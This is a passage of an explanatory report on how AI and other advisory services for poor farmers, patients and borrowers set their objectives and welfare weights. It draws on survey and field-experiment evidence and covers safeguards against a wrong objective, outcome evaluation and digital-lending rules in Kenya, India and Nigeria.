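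In 2018 and 2019, the research organization IDinsight surveyed 1,820 people with low incomes in Ghana and Kenya for GiveWell. Interviewers asked how much they would pay to reduce their own and their children's risk of death. Someone who would pay $40 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of death values preventing a death at $40,000. Interviewers also asked people to choose, as if deciding for their community, between programs that saved lives and programs that gave out cash.

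IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* gives central estimates of the value of preventing a death as $40,721 for someone aged five or older and $65,906 for a younger child. These were 1.7 and 4.9 times the median values of GiveWell's staff. Survey respondents valued the lives of children under five above older lives, while the staff had tended to value them less. GiveWell now uses the survey as one input to its weights, and IDinsight says it led GiveWell to give more to health charities, especially those that save young children, relative to programs that raise incomes.

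The estimates depend heavily on how analysts treat people who refuse to trade lives for cash. According to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, about 38 percent of respondents chose saving children's lives over every cash amount offered, up to $10 million. Suppose 62 out of 100 people value a life at $40,000 and the other 38 always refuse the cash. If an analyst records each refusal as $10 million, the average is about $3.8 million, while the median is still $40,000.

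Refusals may come from confusion about small probabilities or from a wish to look good to the interviewer. GiveWell therefore paid $299,083 for a literature review and pilots of better methods, run in Kenya and India in 2025. IDinsight tried giving people time to think, checking that they understood and rewarding accurate answers, but none of this made the results more consistent or accurate. The Kenyan results were fairly close to those from 2019.

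Many people who refused gave moral reasons, such as the view that no amount of money justifies giving up the chance to save a life. If they mean this, any exchange rate between money and lives misrepresents their values. A farm adviser could treat some dangers this way, for example by never recommending a pesticide that might poison the family's children, however much it would add to the harvest.

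### Working out what a program values

A program's decisions can also reveal its priorities, whatever its managers say they are. Suppose a helpline can call only some of its users. A call is worth $10 to each person in group A and $20 to each person in group B, but the helpline calls group A first. If the helpline considers only the benefit to users, it values a dollar for group A at least twice as much as a dollar for group B.

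Björkegren and colleagues turn this reasoning into a method. They assume that a program ranks households by the welfare it would add by helping each one, which they write as

μ(x) · (Δc + λ₁Δh + λ₂Δs + C).

Here Δc, Δh and Δs are the program's effects on a household's consumption, its children's health and their schooling. The λs measure how much health and schooling count relative to consumption, and C is the value of helping a household regardless of these effects. The welfare weight μ(x) depends on the household's characteristics, such as its size and income. The researchers use a randomized trial to predict the effects on each household, then search for the weights that best explain the program's actual ranking.

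They applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of about $20 a month if they kept up regular school attendance or doctor's visits. The data came from a randomized rollout across 506 villages, and the analysis covers 6,642 households with both a young child and one of school age. The program gave indigenous households much higher priority than similar non-indigenous ones. But indigenous households gained so much more from the program that weighting every household equally would have favored them even more, so the ranking implied a welfare weight 11.7 percent lower for them.

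Björkegren and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the program helped the same number of households but cared about only one outcome.

| Ranking designed to improve | Consumption, compared with the actual ranking | School days missed per child each month | Sick days per child each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ranking | – | 0.168 | 0.637 |
| Schooling only | −0.3% | 0.140 | 0.647 |
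| Health only | −0.9% | 0.171 | 0.567 |
| Consumption only | +2.2% | 0.165 | 0.635 |

The ranking designed for schooling would put richer households first, while the other two would favor poorer and indigenous households. The choice of outcome can therefore determine who gets help, even if nobody intends to favor one group.

The implied weights aren't necessarily what policymakers wanted. Policymakers may have been mistaken about who would gain, and the method assigns no value to any outcome the analyst leaves out. The weights on health and schooling are also very imprecise. The best estimate of the program's implied value for preventing a child's sick day is negative, which is hard to believe. In a survey, 315 Mexican residents valued preventing a sick day at about a third of a day's consumption.

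An auditor could use the same method to check which borrowers or patients an AI system favors. The method requires randomized data on both the people the system would choose and those it would normally turn down, and few lenders have such data.

### Helping the poorest or those who gain most

A designer who chooses consumption as the measure, and gives extra weight to the poor, might expect that helping the poorest people first would do the most good. Haushofer and colleagues tested this using data on 4,749 households eligible for a charity's cash grants in rural Kenya. They used simple household characteristics to predict how much each household would consume without a grant and how much a grant would add.

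The poorest half of households consumed 45 percent less per person than the half with the largest predicted gains. But a grant raised consumption by 64 percent more in that half than in the poorest half. Larger households tended to be better off without a grant and to gain more from one. The poorest households more often had young or elderly heads, while those that gained most tended to have middle-aged heads.

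Haushofer and colleagues then asked which households a planner would choose if an extra dollar counted for more in a poor household than in a rich one. Over a conventional range of such preferences, the planner chose at least as many households from the group that gained most as from the poorest group. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, concludes that choosing households by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive."

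The result changed when the researchers used an index of food security. Poorer households then seemed to gain more, which the researchers attribute to the index reflecting food per person. Every household got the same amount of money, so larger households got less per person. For example, $600 is $300 each for a couple but $100 each for a family of six. When the researchers measured the household's total food consumption instead, the conflict between helping the poorest and helping those who gain most reappeared. Neither measure is clearly right, since a designer may care about each person or about each household.

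The study covers one cash program in one place. The conflict may be greater for advice. A poor family can eat better with a cash grant, but a fertilizer recommendation is useless to a family that can't buy fertilizer. An adviser that focused on the farmers with the largest expected gains could mainly serve those with land and credit. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a program could give cash to those who gain most while working separately to remove whatever stops the poorest from benefiting.

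### Measuring welfare and optimizing it

One response to these difficulties is to measure welfare as well as possible and build systems to raise it. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that designers can't avoid value judgments by leaving welfare out, since even equal weights are a decision about how to distribute benefits. Writing the weights down at least lets other people see them and argue for different ones.

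This approach requires little effort from users. A farmer who can't read and has only an hour before dark may prefer one good recommendation to a discussion of her options. The system can also compare thousands of plans across many years of weather, which she can't do herself.

A farmer has little power over the objective of the service that advises her. In welfare economics, a "social planner" sets the objective's weights on society's behalf. In an advisory service, whoever builds or pays for it plays that role, and a farmer who would disagree with the weights may never learn what they are. Rosenfeld and Xu accept that a planner has to find out what people want and how they will respond, but a farmer has no way to make the planner do this.

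### Informing people and letting them choose

Another response is to explain the options and let each person decide. The farmer knows how much maize she has in store, whether her daughter will be home to help with the weeding, and what she owes her brother. A designer who lets her choose doesn't need to measure or weight any of this. But farmers often lack the information they need to choose. VoxDev reports that official recommendations rarely mention how much the returns to fertilizer vary with crop prices.

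An experiment in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala suggests that giving farmers freedom to choose can make them follow good advice for longer. In *Autonomy and Specificity in Agricultural Technology Adoption*, Corral, Giné and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 678 maize farmers into five groups. Four groups received soil tests, recommendations, and visits and training from extension workers. Three of these four also received a grant worth about $150 for farm inputs. Two of these groups could spend it only on recommended inputs. The third could buy anything in the shop, according to UC Davis' *Fertilizer Recommendations and In-kind Subsidies Increase Uptake and Yields*.

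In the first season, farmers who could spend the grant freely followed the advice as much as farmers who were required to follow it. Two years later, the farmers who had a choice were using an average of 0.45 more of the recommended practices, according to J-PAL's *Encouraging Technology Adoption in Agriculture through Recommendations and In-Kind Transfers*. They were also more likely to remember the recommendations and had more trust in the organizations that gave them. Corral and colleagues suggest that having a choice led these farmers to pay more attention.

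The freedom had no detectable effect on yields or profits. Farmers with any kind of grant harvested 12 to 17 percent more than those in the comparison group, but their profits didn't rise significantly. They may have kept up the practices because of benefits that weren't counted in profits, or because they mistakenly thought the practices were profitable.

These farmers also had far more support than most chatbot users. Extension workers visited their plots three times and held three training sessions, and the grant let the farmers experiment at little cost. Without such help, choice can do harm, as it did for struggling Kenyan entrepreneurs who used the GPT-4 business assistant. Pictures and spoken explanations can make choices easier for people who can't read, but they can't help a borrower who has only one willing lender.

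### Letting users set the goals

A third response lets users or their representatives decide what the service should be about. Otherwise, even a farmer who can choose freely between two fertilizer plans has no say in whether the service should be about fertilizer at all. High, Singh and Nemes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, see the purpose of advice as learning, in which farmers help produce knowledge as well as receive it. They favor "double-loop" learning, in which a farmer who wants more maize doesn't just find a better way to grow it, as in ordinary learning, but also asks with her neighbors whether they should be aiming for more maize.

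High and colleagues find that the chatbot Farmer.Chat improves access and personalizes its advice but still tends toward one-way communication with individuals. They argue that it needs to work through social groups farmers already trust and let farmers' responses shape the service. This would give users a broader role than rating replies, but it is also harder to build into an app.

Examples from outside AI show how much users' powers matter. PROGRESA presented its list of eligible households at community meetings, but the meetings changed the status of only a few households, and residents had no say in the formula behind the list. Corral and colleagues cite research in which Indian farmers broke irrigation rules less often when they had written the rules themselves. That research was observational, so villages that cooperate well may be better at both writing rules and keeping them.

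Letting representatives decide brings back the conflict between helping those most in need and helping those who would gain most. Haushofer and colleagues cite a study of chiefs in Malawi who distributed farm inputs to people in need. Compared with a strict poverty formula, the chiefs favored households that would get higher returns from the inputs. This may reflect useful local knowledge, but the poorest residents might not have chosen it.

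Meetings suit people who can't read, and a group can reject a bad objective more effectively than one farmer can. But meetings take time the poorest may not have, and women with children to look after may be unable to come. Wealthier farmers may dominate the discussion. A group that meets once, before the software is built, has no way to enforce its decision later.

Who should decide depends on the decision. It makes sense to leave crop choice to the household, which bears the results and knows its own stores and debts. But individual choice can't settle how a health service should divide its calls among thousands of women, so users need some collective say in the rule. In both cases somebody still has to measure outcomes, because choices and votes don't show whether people became better off.

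### Who sets the goal in practice

Funders usually make the first decision, which is what kind of help to offer. The Gates Foundation paid for the project behind Nutrient Expert, the choice experiment with its future users, and the five AI prototypes in Kenya and Bihar. The Nigerian farmers could say which kind of fertilizer advice they preferred, but not whether they would have preferred help with storage or insurance. GiveWell goes further than most funders by asking people how they value different kinds of help, though it still decides how much weight to give their answers.

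Governments can impose a goal on everyone, as Rwanda did with its crop targets, or change one without consulting the people affected. In 2003, Mexico adopted a new poverty score that gave older and smaller households higher priority. Lenders normally choose repayment or profit as their objective, and a loan score that accounts for borrowers' welfare would change that only if lenders agreed to use it.

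Some advisers earn money from the inputs they recommend. On the invented maize field from the fertilizer section, the farmer earns most with 75 kg of nitrogen per hectare. Suppose the company that runs an app gets a 10 percent commission on the nitrogen she buys. If the app's objective gives a dollar of commission the same weight as a dollar of her profit, it recommends 82.5 kg, which costs her only 56 cents. If commission gets ten times the weight, the app recommends 150 kg. Compared with the 75 kg dose, the company earns an extra $11.25 and she loses $56.25. The 150 kg dose also produces the largest harvest, so a company that reported only yields could present this as a success.

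The Mexican experiment shows that such an app might have to give up income to give good advice. Before the experiment began, farmers were using 77 percent more urea than was recommended based on soil tests, but only about 28 percent of the recommended potassium chloride. A laboratory tested the soil, an extension company explained the results, and a separate dealer sold the fertilizer. *Appropriate Technology Use and Autonomy*, a later version of the study, reports that the program reduced total fertilizer use without reducing yields, so an adviser paid by the bag would have lost money by giving the same advice.

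## How can a system limit the harm if its objective is wrong?

An advisory system's objective will be partly wrong even if no one earns a commission from its advice. Fertilizer prices change, designers forget the cost of weeding, and no survey covers everything a family cares about. Developers can limit the harm without knowing where the mistake is by restricting what the system recommends and checking what happens to the people who follow its advice.

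### Limits on what the system may recommend

A developer can start by restricting the system to a list of permitted actions. A fertilizer adviser, for example, might be allowed to recommend only products that local shops stock, in doses agronomists have tested nearby. Limits help because a flawed objective tends to do the most harm at the extremes, where designers have the least data. Without upper limits, Agri-SCHOLAR's optimizer put about 40 times a normal season's nitrogen on a simulated field in one week. But a limit can rule out an unusual plan that would have worked, and it covers only the dangers designers thought of.

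Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes a way to limit harm without listing the dangers in advance. The system starts with plans that people already trust, such as those agronomists have written for similar farms. It ranks them by its objective, then picks one at random from the top tenth. The expected harm from anything the objective leaves out is then at most ten times the average for the trusted plans. If one trusted plan in 1,000 would ruin the farmer for a reason the objective ignores, the system has at most a 1 in 100 chance of picking a ruinous plan, whereas a system that always takes the highest-scoring plan might pick one every time.

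How much this guarantee helps depends on how good the trusted plans are. It would have done little for the farmers in Busia, where the official maize package itself lost money. It also gives up some of the benefit of the best plans, and nobody seems to have tried it with farmers.

### A floor under bad seasons

A loss floor excludes any plan that would leave the farmer with too little in a bad season. The developer can measure this by expected shortfall, which is the farmer's average income in, say, the worst fifth of seasons. A fixed floor can leave the poorest families with no acceptable plan. If a farmer can expect at most $220 in a bad season whatever she does, a floor of $250 excludes every plan, including the one she already follows. A relative floor avoids this by limiting how much worse off she could be than under her current practice.

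A floor on losses lowers average income, and the reduction can be large. In Dercon and Christiaensen's Ethiopian simulation, fertilizer lowered returns by 249 birr per hectare in a very dry year. A floor that allowed a loss of at most 100 birr would have excluded fertilizer on the average plot, even though fertilizer paid off in a normal year. Many poor farmers may accept that trade, since those in the Nigerian choice experiment said they would give up much of their expected yield for fewer bad years. The floor also can't protect against a kind of disaster that is missing from the data.

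### Agreement across welfare weights

Designers who can't agree on exact welfare weights may still agree on a range. One might treat a day of unpaid weeding as free, while another values it at the local wage. If a plan beats the farmer's current practice under both assumptions, the designers don't have to settle which is right. An adviser can test each plan against every set of weights in the range and recommend it only if it beats current practice under all of them.

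This rule favors the status quo. The wider the range, the fewer plans pass, so a farmer with poor habits may keep them. The rule makes no sense when the current practice is dangerous, such as spraying a banned pesticide. Somebody also has to choose the range and the list of outcomes. If schooling isn't on the list, a plan can pass even if a daughter has to miss class to weed. As with random choice among trusted plans, the case for this rule is mostly theoretical so far.

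### Offering options or passing the case to a person

A short menu lets the farmer use knowledge the designers lack, such as who will be home for the weeding. For each option, she needs to know the cost and what it would probably leave her in a good season and a bad one. Menus take time, and some people will take the first option. Others may choose badly, as some of the Kenyan entrepreneurs with the GPT-4 assistant seem to have done. Every option should therefore already meet the limits and the loss floor.

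A system can decline to advise or pass the question to an agronomist or nurse when it is uncertain. Low model confidence is a useful trigger when a photograph of a leaf is blurred, but it doesn't detect a wrong objective, because a system that maximizes yield can predict yield with high confidence even when yield is the wrong goal. Better triggers for that problem use facts about the person, such as a plan that would take most of her cash or a serious loss after earlier advice.

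Passing questions to human experts mainly requires staff time. Suppose a service has 460,000 users, as many people as Digital Green's chatbot has reached, and each asks ten questions a season. If 2 percent of the questions go to an agronomist who spends 20 minutes on each, the service needs about 31,000 hours of work a season, or 31 agronomists working 1,000 hours each. If 20 percent do, it needs about 310 agronomists.

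Reviewers can reject good advice as well as bad. Clinicians using AI Consult often didn't fully follow alerts that experts judged sound. Declining to answer can also cause harm, because a farmer may turn instead to a shop that profits from what it recommends. The system should explain what it is unsure about and name someone who can help.

### A fertilizer adviser, step by step

One specification can include all these safeguards. In this invented example, a farmer can spend $80 before planting without borrowing, the local farm wage is $4 a day, and four seasons in five are good.

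- **Quantity maximized:** average income from the field per season, after input costs.
- **Permitted plans:** products in local shops, at doses tested in the area.
- **Cash limit:** inputs may cost no more than the $80.
- **Loss floor:** average income in the worst fifth of seasons may be no more than $10 below what her current practice would give.
- **Agreement:** the plan must beat current practice whether a dollar in a bad season counts the same as one in a good season or up to five times as much, and whether a day of unpaid work costs nothing or up to $4.
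- **Fallback:** if no plan passes, she should keep her current practice.
- **Human review:** an agronomist takes the case if two crop models disagree about whether a plan passes, if the farmer's answers conflict, or if she reports a serious loss after earlier advice.

The system is considering three plans.

| Plan | Cash needed | Income, good season | Income, bad season | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
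| Current practice | $20 | $400 | $220 | $364 |
| A: drought-tolerant seed, full fertilizer, hired pump | $190 | $540 | $230 | $478 |
| B: large dose at planting | $75 | $510 | $130 | $434 |
| C: small dose at planting, more if the rains come | $50 | $460 | $215 | $411 |

If the adviser follows only its objective, it recommends A. The cash limit rules out A. The loss floor then rules out B, because B leaves the farmer $90 worse off than current practice in a bad season. C costs her only $5 in a bad season, so it stays.

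C also takes ten more days of unpaid work than current practice. Let k be the weight on a bad-season dollar and v the value of a day's work. The weighted gain from switching to C is

0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 5k − 10v = 48 − k − 10v.

It ranges from $47, when k is 1 and v is 0, to $3, when k is 5 and v is 4, so C narrowly passes. If the wage were $5, C would fail at the highest values of k and v, and the adviser would tell her to keep her current practice.

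| Rules applied | Plan removed | Best plan left | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | A | $478 |
| Cash limit | A | B | $434 |
| Cash limit and loss floor | B | C | $411 |
| All three rules | – | C | $411 |

With both rules in place, the farmer earns $67 a season less from C than she would from A, but $47 more than from current practice. The cash limit accounts for $44 of the $67, but she couldn't have paid for A anyway. If she borrowed the missing $110 at 20 percent for the season, A would leave her with $208 in a bad season, $2 below the floor. A grant would let her use A without falling below the floor. If the cash limit alone rules out the best plan for many farmers, the program should probably offer money as well as advice.

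The loss floor accounts for the other $23. Whether that is a real loss depends on what other money the farmer has. Under the logarithmic utility used earlier, if she lives on this income alone, C is worth about $395 a season to her and B about $388. If she had $2,000 in savings, B would be worth about $20 more to her than C. An adviser with data on her savings could relax the floor and show her both plans.

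Suppose a second crop model predicts that C will earn $445 in a good season instead of $460. At the harshest weights, the gain becomes a loss of $9. Because the models disagree, the case goes to an agronomist, who phones the farmer and asks what she would otherwise do with those ten days. The farmer says there is no paid work at that time of year. If that means a day of her time is worth at most $1, C passes under both models, with a gain of at least $33 under the first and $21 under the second. If the agronomist doesn't phone before planting, the farmer keeps her current practice and forgoes the gain.

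### Checking outcomes when nobody complains

The specification relies on predicted incomes, so the operator still has to find out what farmers actually earned. The most direct way is to choose a comparison group at random and give it the service later. Under the assumptions for northern Nigeria, detecting a 10 percent loss takes about 1,440 farmers in each group.

An operator can't keep people away from an app that anyone can download, but it can choose at random whom to invite. Suppose half of the invited farmers use the app, compared with 10 percent of the others, and average income is $8 higher in the invited group. The invitation got 40 percent of farmers to use the app, so the app's effect on those farmers is $8 ÷ 0.4, or $20. This assumes that the invitation affects income only by getting people to use the app. Because the difference between the groups is only 40 percent of the app's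 effect, each group has to be 1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25 times as big as it would be if the operator could control who used the app, or about 9,000 farmers.

The operator also needs a short survey of a random sample that includes people who have stopped using the service. Visiting everyone who doesn't answer the phone may cost too much, but interviewers can visit a random few. Suppose 1,200 of 2,000 farmers answer the phone, and 10 percent of them have lost money. Interviewers then reach a random one in five of the other 800 at home, and 30 percent of these have lost money. The estimate for the whole sample is 18 percent, almost twice the phone survey's figure. Surveying the comparison group in the same way would show how many farmers would have lost money without the advice.

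### Predicting a late outcome from early signals

Some harms take years to appear, as when a loan leads a family to sell land. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signals to predict a late outcome. Researchers first need older data that include both. They use them to fit a model of the late outcome Y, such as income two years later, given the early signals S, such as spending, debt and crop growth. In a new experiment, they measure only S, calculate the predicted Y for each person, and compare the averages:

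estimated effect = average E[Y | S] with the service − average E[Y | S] without it.

The method assumes that the service affects the late outcome only through the measured signals, and that these signals predict the outcome as well in the new experiment as they did in the older data. Athey and her co-authors tested it on a job-training experiment in California, where employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years.

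Farm advice could easily break both assumptions. Suppose that in past data, each extra point of crop greenness in satellite images was associated with $5 more income, mostly because greener fields had better soil or more rain. New advice then leads farmers to buy $55 of fertilizer on credit, which raises greenness by eight points. The index predicts a gain of $40, but the farmers lose $15. Adding debt and input spending to the index would correct this error, but adding more measures of plant growth wouldn't.

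An index can also understate a benefit. In the mMitra program, an index based on listening time would have missed any benefit that mothers got directly from talking with the health worker. And if the older data behind an index include no drought, the index can't show how new farming advice will perform in one.

Researchers can use the index as an early warning, then follow at least one group of users until the late outcome can be measured. Developers shouldn't train the adviser to raise the index, because that would turn it into another proxy objective.

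### Is it fair to withhold a service?

People reasonably object to comparison groups because someone who might have benefited has to wait. The objection is strongest when the benefit is already clear. A trial of a reminder app should not withhold tuberculosis drugs, but it can give every patient the drugs and randomly assign the reminders. The mMitra trials used this design, with every woman receiving the recorded messages.

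The objection to making some farmers wait for a service is weaker when nobody knows whether the service helps. Suppose advice is worth $20 a season to each farmer. If 1,440 farmers wait one season for it, they give up $28,800 in total. If the advice instead costs each user $20 a season and goes to 460,000 people without a test, they lose $9.2 million every season until someone notices. The smaller loss doesn't by itself justify the trial, because the farmers who wait didn't volunteer to bear it for everyone else. An operator can ask for their consent, pay them for answering surveys and give them the service first if it works. Independent reviewers should also check the results partway through and stop the trial if one group of farmers is doing much worse.

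The operator often has to leave some people out anyway. If a program can train farmers in only 100 villages this year, choosing the villages by lottery is at least as fair as starting with those nearest the road. If even a delay is unacceptable, the operator can compare two versions of the service instead.

### What the law asks of digital lenders

These measures depend on the operator wanting to know whether the objective is wrong. Outside authorities can require them, and digital lending has the most detailed rules of the services discussed here. Kenya's outstanding digital loans doubled in a year to 153.8 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion) in June 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026). Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026) reports that the country had 281 licensed digital lenders by October.

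Kenya's central bank published new regulations for lenders that don't take deposits around the start of October 2026. They include at least one fine missing from the previous year's draft, according to Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms*. The draft (Central Bank of Kenya, 2025) shows the general approach. It bans reckless lending, threats and public shaming, and requires lenders to get approval for new products and price changes. It also limits the interest a lender can recover on a bad loan to the principal still owed. A bill now before parliament would add a similar cap to consumer protection law, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

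India's main rules, the Digital Lending Directions of May 2025, require lenders to give borrowers a summary of key facts and at least one day to cancel without penalty (Reserve Bank of India, 2025). An app that works with several lenders must show all the matching offers, with their annual cost and penalty charges, and must not steer people toward one of them. This requirement is a legal version of the option menu, but it covers only prices, not the chance that a loan will leave the borrower worse off. In a separate draft on responsible conduct by non-bank lenders, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) proposed reorganizing some of its rules, so parts of the Directions may since have moved.

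Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission (FCCPC) requires digital lenders to provide clear terms and reply to complaints within 48 hours under its *Digital, Electronic, Online, or Non-Traditional Consumer Lending Regulations, 2025* (2025). A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 100 million naira or 1 percent of its turnover, whichever is greater. The regulations took effect in July 2025, and Templars' *The FCCPC Sets Deadline for Registration of Digital Lenders* (2025) gives January 5, 2026 as the deadline for full compliance.

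| | Kenya (2025 draft) | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before lending | Reasonable steps to assess ability to repay | Age, occupation and income, at a minimum | Ability to repay "in a sustainable manner" |
| Lending more | 30 days' notice, and the customer must accept | Higher limit only if the borrower asks | No automatic or pre-authorized loans |
| Borrower's phone contacts | No unsolicited calls or messages to them | Apps may not read the contact list | Lenders must confirm that apps can't read them |
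| Applies to licensed banks as lenders | No | Yes | No |

None of these provisions requires a lender to show that its loans leave borrowers better off. They cover licensing, disclosure, data, complaints and fair collection, and the check on ability to repay comes closest to addressing welfare. But lenders' models may not measure that ability. In an older article about Kenya, the Center for Financial Inclusion points out that scoring models identify who is willing to repay, not who can afford to. It urges lenders to define overindebtedness and collect data on how their clients fare.

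The rules may still help borrowers a good deal. India's ban on automatic limit increases, for example, restricts a practice that the Egyptian loan experiment suggests could harm some reliable customers. But the regulators haven't required evidence that the rules help borrowers, either. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026) lists better compliance as a benefit of its new regulations, gives no estimate of their effect on borrowers, and states that they "will not impact the Public." Its cost-benefit passage mostly discusses banks, which the draft regulations exempt, so the wording may come from another document.

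Kenya's 2021 law on digital lenders exempts banks, so it missed most of the market. In *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks, and structural power*, Upadhyaya, Weitzberg and Bonyo cite estimates from 2019 and 2020 that the mobile operator Safaricom and its partner banks, whose products include M-Shwari, controlled over 80 percent of Kenya's digital credit market. They attribute the gap in the law to the economic weight of these companies and the government's preference for leaving markets alone, and found no sign of open lobbying. Other laws cover the banks, but a borrower's protection shouldn't depend on which kind of company owns the app.

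Regulators could build on existing reporting rules when asking for evidence of benefit. Nigerian lenders already have to report twice a year on the number and value of their loans, the interest and fees they collect, and the complaints they receive. The commission could add an independent survey of applicants just above and just below each lender's approval cutoff, the comparison Brailovskaya and colleagues made in Malawi. No lender would have to refuse anyone at random. The survey would show whether a loan helps applicants the lender only just accepts, but not whether it helps the lender's best customers.

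### Rules for farm and health advice

Kenya, India and Nigeria seem to have no comparable rules for farm advice. Their governments regulate the products instead. A company normally has to register a pesticide and get its label approved before selling it, but the developer of an app that recommends the pesticide doesn't have to show that farmers profit from using it. Some richer places license advisers. For instance, a 2009 European Union directive requires member states to set up training and certification for people who advise on pesticides. Certification tests what advisers know, much as comparing a chatbot's replies with model answers tests what the chatbot knows.

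Health has stricter rules, but they cover only some kinds of advice. A new medicine generally has to help patients in trials before regulators approve it. Software that diagnoses illness or recommends treatment can count as a medical device, and its maker then usually has to show that it is safe and performs as intended. Performing as intended may mean little more than being accurate, but the AI Consult trials found fewer clinical errors without a clear change in recovery. The rules often don't cover a recorded message that reminds a woman to take iron tablets, though they do cover the tablets themselves.

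India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of 2020 barred AI platforms from counseling patients or prescribing medicine, but let them support a doctor, who had to give the final advice. Such a rule guards against some dangerous mistakes. However, it also keeps AI advice from people who can't reach a doctor, and it doesn't show whether patients do better.

Funders may have more influence than regulators over farm advice and health calls for now, because many of these services depend on grants. A funder could make its grant conditional on a comparison group and an independent survey, and require the operator to publish the results even if they are disappointing.
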